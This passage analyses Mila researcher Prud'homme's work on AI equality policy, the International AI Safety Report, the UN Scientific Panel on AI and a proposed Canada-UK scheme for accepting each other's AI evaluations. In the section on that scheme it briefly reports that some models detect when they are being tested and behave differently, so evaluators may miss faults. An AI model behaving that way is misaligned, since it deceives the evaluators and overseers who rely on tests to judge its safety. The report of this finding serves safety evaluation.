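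Their examples are weaker than their argument. One is Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, which Mila itself runs with the Indigenous charity Indspire, and they give no results for it. Another is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries' policies and commitments. It is useful for holding governments to their promises, but a country can have excellent policies that change little for the people they are meant to help, which is the gap between formal and substantive equality.

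Prud'homme and Ricaurte also claim that action on equality is among the areas of AI governance that receive "the least investment". Neither the essay nor *AI for Everyone?*, Mila's lightly edited version of it, gives figures or a source for this. Testing the claim would require comparing spending on equality with spending on other areas, such as safety, privacy and standards, and deciding where to count projects that serve several aims. The claim may be true, but Prud'homme and Ricaurte are asking for more investment in their own field.

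In his own, shorter statement at the launch, Prud'homme said that "robust regulatory frameworks are urgently needed" to prevent harm, and that inclusive policies would improve the "quality, usability and effectiveness" of AI systems. The first point is more forceful than his 2023 call for regulation. The second appeals to people who care more about good products than about equality, but it does not always hold, since a hiring model that drops a useful predictor for fairness may become less accurate. Ricaurte also called for a "robust regulatory framework" in the same press release, so the wording may not be Prud'homme's own.

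### Uptake and political retreat

Anita Anand, then president of Canada's Treasury Board, attended the launch. Her attendance was significant because the board sets rules for how federal departments use technology, but it did not commit the government to any recommendation. Some of the proposed instruments were already law or policy before the report came out, so they can't be counted as its results. Since 2019 a Treasury Board directive has required federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems, and the EU AI Act includes fundamental rights assessments for some high-risk uses.

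Moyo (2025), in *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, built a training session on internet governance around the report. Participants discussed how to fit the report's ideas into African national and regional policies.

The political climate worsened soon after the launch. In January 2025, Canada's AI bill lapsed and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and civil rights. The following month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for inclusive AI. Canada signed, but health researcher Jemal Demeke complained in the Wellesley Institute's *Action Summit in Paris highlights Canada’s need to legislate equity in AI* that Canadian legislation showed a "striking lack of commitment to equity". In April, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices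 that, like the hiring model, are neutral on paper but disadvantage a particular group.

Hellegren Létourneau wrote the guide for officials who accept a duty to promote equality, and it contains no strategy for dealing with a government that rejects that duty. In the essay, Prud'homme and Ricaurte acknowledge only that what is realistic will depend on a country's laws, resources and willingness to cooperate. The recommendation on equality bodies is the most likely to survive a change of government, because an independent commission with its own legal powers could keep bringing cases after ministers lost interest, though they could still cut its budget.

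## Frontier AI safety and international coordination

While co-leading the equality project, Prud'homme worked on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can do many kinds of tasks. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report. Bengio chairs it, and the first edition, published in January 2025, drew on 96 experts, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*.

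### How the report is made

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, describes how the report is written and reviewed. More than 30 writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early versions. The full draft then goes to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton, to companies and civil society groups, and to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to adopt, and Bengio has final responsibility.

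The countries' nominees give only technical feedback and cannot veto a finding, whereas governments on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team can therefore work faster, and governments cannot weaken conclusions they dislike. The drawback is that no government has agreed to the conclusions.

AI changes too quickly for a yearly report to stay current, so the team also publishes shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first covered new training methods that let AI reason step by step, and what they mean for biological weapons, cyberattacks and human oversight.

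The 2026 edition lists Prud'homme as a member of the report's secretariat, along with four Mila colleagues and nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute, and not as a writer or adviser. Mila includes the 2025 edition and the first Key Update in his publications. He appears at the end of both author lists beside Jonathan Barry, who is also on the secretariat from Mila, which suggests that he had the same role then. The report's disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of its writers or even its chair, so there is still less reason to attribute its findings to a member of the secretariat.

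He also attended a 2025 conference in Singapore where scientists agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Mila lists the resulting *Singapore Consensus*, which has dozens of co-authors, among his publications. It divides the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them after release, and it relies on "defence in depth", or several imperfect safeguards in a row. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks let only 0.1% through if their failures are independent, but close to 10% if the same method defeats all three.

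### The September 2025 talk

The fullest record of Prud'homme's thinking on AI safety is a summary of a talk he gave in Montreal on 19 September 2025, to about twenty invited researchers and lawyers at the Quebec Court of Appeal. The organisers wrote the summary in their own words, and it appears in *Shaping the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Regulation*, published by IVADO, a Montreal research consortium. It may contain slips, since it gives the number of contributing experts as "over 70", well below Mila's figure, and its references cite the interim report of 2024.

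Prud'homme stressed that the safety report is a scientific assessment, not a strategy. A minister could accept all of its findings and still oppose any particular AI law. His equality project, by contrast, advised governments on what to do.

Prud'homme described AI as advancing rapidly in reasoning and programming. He said agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could browse the web, write code and do research but struggled with complex reasoning over many steps. That description is now out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Prud'homme also said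 experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow or speed up dramatically. So far, those who expected fast progress have been closer to right.

Prud'homme counted scams, biased outputs and child sexual abuse material as established harms, and cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of human control as emerging ones. Cyberattacks are now an established harm. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) refers to a run of headlines about AI agents hacking governments.

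#### The evidence dilemma

Prud'homme emphasised what the report calls the "evidence dilemma": policymakers can act on a risk with limited evidence, or wait for proof that may come too late. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of an accident that costs $100 billion. If the accident has a probability *p* without the safeguard, the expected saving is

(*p* / 2) × $100 billion = $50 billion × *p*,

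so the safeguard is worth its price when *p* is above 2%. If some experts put *p* at 0.5% and others at 10%, they will give a minister opposite advice, and neither group can prove its number before the accident either happens or doesn't.

The calculation assumes that the safeguard works. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench useless or harmful measures. IVADO's summary of the talk puts more weight on the danger of being unprepared, but it does not report that Prud'homme favoured early action. Governments could partly resolve this dilemma by starting with measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and informative. Compulsory reporting of AI accidents, for example, costs little and would narrow the disagreement about *p*.

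Companies face the same choice. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They had no proof of danger, but they could easily adjust the safeguards later.

#### Open-weight models

Prud'homme used open-weight models to illustrate the dilemma. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone run, study and change the model. This helps researchers and makes AI more transparent, but it also helps criminals. Users can strip out the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors them, and the developer cannot recall it.

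The benefits of open weights go largely to people with little money. A general ban would hurt work like Mila's modern slavery project, which relied on the open-weight model Llama, and researchers in poorer countries even more. A narrower rule could apply only to models found to have dangerous abilities, but developers would have to test for these before release, since afterwards it is too late. The summary does not record which approach Prud'homme prefers.

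#### The politics of "AI safety"

He also discussed how the term "AI safety" had become politicised, though IVADO does not report what he said about it. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name, while Canada has kept the word in its own.

The argument over names has since spread. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot*, describes an American campaign to have other governments call AI "super intelligence". A September 2026 executive order defines the new term to cover everything that "artificial intelligence" covers. Bello objects that researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans across the board. If the word applies to every chatbot, laws can no longer use it to set the threshold for stricter checks.

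#### Middle powers and the Global South

Prud'homme wanted middle powers and multilateral organisations to be involved in governing AI. Middle powers are states such as Canada that have diplomatic and scientific influence but, unlike the United States and China, do not lead the AI race. The organisers say in a separate news item, IVADO's *Shaping the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), that he "advocated for strengthened multilateral cooperation". This is the closest the record of the talk comes to a policy position of his own.

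Canada has since done much of what he asked for. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), in September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened ministers from like-minded countries, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a call for control of frontier AI models. In November, Canada joined the Paris call for AI safety and security. Its signatories describe safe AI as a "common responsibility" in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere also joined, according to Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). There is no sign that Prud'homme's talk influenced any of this.

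Signing an agreement does not give a government access to the technology. The most capable models are often unreleased, and most of the companies that have them are outside Canada and Europe. Bello therefore wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand visibility into these models. The best argument for cooperation among middle powers is that a company could more easily ignore Canada alone than Canada and the whole European market.

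Prud'homme added that large language models matter less to many people in the Global South than access to technology, inequality and other local priorities. Low usage partly supports his point, as Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people probably use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But AI can harm people who never use it. A criminal can use an AI agent to attack a hospital in a country where hardly anyone uses chatbots, and the hospital may have less money to defend itself. Poorer countries therefore have reason to care about frontier risks, even if these are not their first concern.

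### Extreme risks and present harms

Some critics go further and argue that focusing on extreme risks draws attention away from present harms. They say that parliamentary time, research money and news coverage are limited, and that people already wronged by an algorithm should not have to wait while experts debate machines that do not exist. Talk of godlike AI may also make the companies that sell AI look more impressive.

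The House of Commons industry committee heard this objection in February 2024, while studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Bengio disagreed and urged MPs to pass the bill quickly even if imperfect, because AI as capable as humans might arrive within decades or even a few years. Since legislation is slow, a parliament that waits for a danger to appear will regulate it late. The bill's later collapse supports his point, since it left Canada without a general law to deal with either kind of harm.

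Prud'homme has not answered the objection directly in any recorded statement. A month after Bengio signed the pause letter of March 2023, Prud'homme and host Emilie Nicolas discussed two open letters on Canadaland's podcast episode *(Détours) Robots vs Humanité* (2023). One letter urged caution in AI research, and the other urged Ottawa to legislate faster. The episode's description mentions ethical problems, dangers and the role of science journalists, but attributes no opinion to him. There is no evidence that he signed the pause letter.

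In August 2025 he told Legal Tech News, in *Are We Up to the Challenge of Taming Advanced AI?*, that there was no reason to accept that "AI belongs to just a few people". Either side of the dispute could say this. Someone worried about inequality could mean that a few companies take the profits, and someone worried about catastrophe could mean that a few executives risk everyone's safety.

His work suggests that he does not see the two concerns as competing. In the Montreal talk, he listed biased outputs and loss of control together as risks, then brought up the priorities of the Global South. But the complaint he and Ricaurte made about low investment in equality is close to the critics' point about limited resources.

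The safety report now gives the critics some support. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition omits them to focus on frontier risks, where scientific uncertainty is greatest. Bengio and colleagues present this as a division of labour with other bodies, including the UN Scientific Panel. That is reasonable if the other bodies cover the omitted subjects, but the UN panel's first report found the evidence on AI's environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions.

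### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN Scientific Panel is the clearest example of Mila trying to shape an institution before it existed. A UN advisory body had recommended such a panel in September 2024, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), and governments agreed to create one that month. In January 2025 Mila, which had not originated the idea, held a workshop on how to design the panel, and in March it published a policy paper. Mila's summary doesn't list the paper's authors, so there is no basis for crediting the paper to Prud'homme.

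The General Assembly adopted the panel's design by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to Mila, the paper's recommendations were meant to make the panel scientifically independent, legitimate and relevant to policy. The panel has met some of these aims more fully than others.

**Independence.** The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, though disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. According to the United Nations, a UN secretariat supports the members but does not direct their work, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the first report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

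Bengio leads the safety report and co-leads the UN panel with Ressa, so agreement between the report and the panel is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. Contributors to the 2023 Mila–UNESCO book wanted all countries to be included, and this goes some way towards that.

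Inclusion can conflict with expertise, because most frontier research takes place in a few countries. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's success depends on balancing independence, expertise and political legitimacy. Morse, Trager and Lall, researchers at Oxford, identified much the same problem in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), and drew on nuclear, aviation and climate bodies for a design that would balance rigour with legitimacy. Several groups gave the UN similar advice, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result is due to Mila.

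The panel must write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its preliminary report of July 2026 found that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Mila describes the lack of recommendations as a choice that protects the panel from politics, but the General Assembly had already ruled out recommendations. The members presented their findings in Geneva in July to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum that is open to every country but has no regulatory power, so governments do not have to act on the report.

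The panel is also not allowed to study military uses of AI. Catherine Régis, who co-edited the 2023 book with Prud'homme, criticized this gap when they spoke in the same session in Montreal. She also noted that consulting widely would slow the panel and that the UN had not yet settled its funding. Funding affects the panel's independence as well as its speed, since a panel that relies on a few donors may hesitate to offend them.

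### Accepting another country's evaluations

Cooperation between two countries may be easier than global cooperation. Under the three-tier "traffic-light" scheme that Mila and CETaS propose, Canada and the UK would accept some of each other's evaluations of AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but each would keep the final decision. The idea comes from aviation, where a regulator can rely on a foreign partner's safety approval instead of repeating every test. As with the UN paper, Mila's summary names no authors.

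Suppose a Quebec electricity company wants an AI assistant to advise its engineers, and British evaluators have already tested it. Assume green means accepting their result, amber means accepting it after extra checks, and red means starting again. Suppose also that Canada allows at most 2% of attempted attacks on the assistant to succeed.

- **Green.** The British team made 1,000 attempts in English, and 5 succeeded, or 0.5%. Canada accepts this result for English-speaking engineers who use the same version of the assistant.
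- **Amber.** Most of the company's engineers work in French, which the British did not test. Canada makes 200 attempts in French, and 12 succeed, or 6%. The developer must fix the problem before these engineers can use the assistant.
- **Red.** The company later wants the assistant to open and close circuit breakers by itself. The British tested it only as an adviser, so Canada carries out a full evaluation of its own.

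The scheme would save Canada from repeating 1,000 tests and let its evaluators concentrate on what is different in Canada. But AI is harder to certify than an aircraft. A developer may change a model every few weeks, and each change could invalidate the earlier result. Bengio and colleagues also report that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. If British evaluators miss a fault for this reason, Canada will repeat the mistake by accepting their result, whereas a separate Canadian test might have caught it.

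Access to models is another weak point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A company that expects a bad result could refuse, leaving Canada with no British evaluation to accept.

In October 2026 the two governments renewed their partnership on AI security. They agreed to work on compatible standards, share information about frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office's announcement does not mention the Mila–CETaS proposal or commit either country to accepting the other's results.
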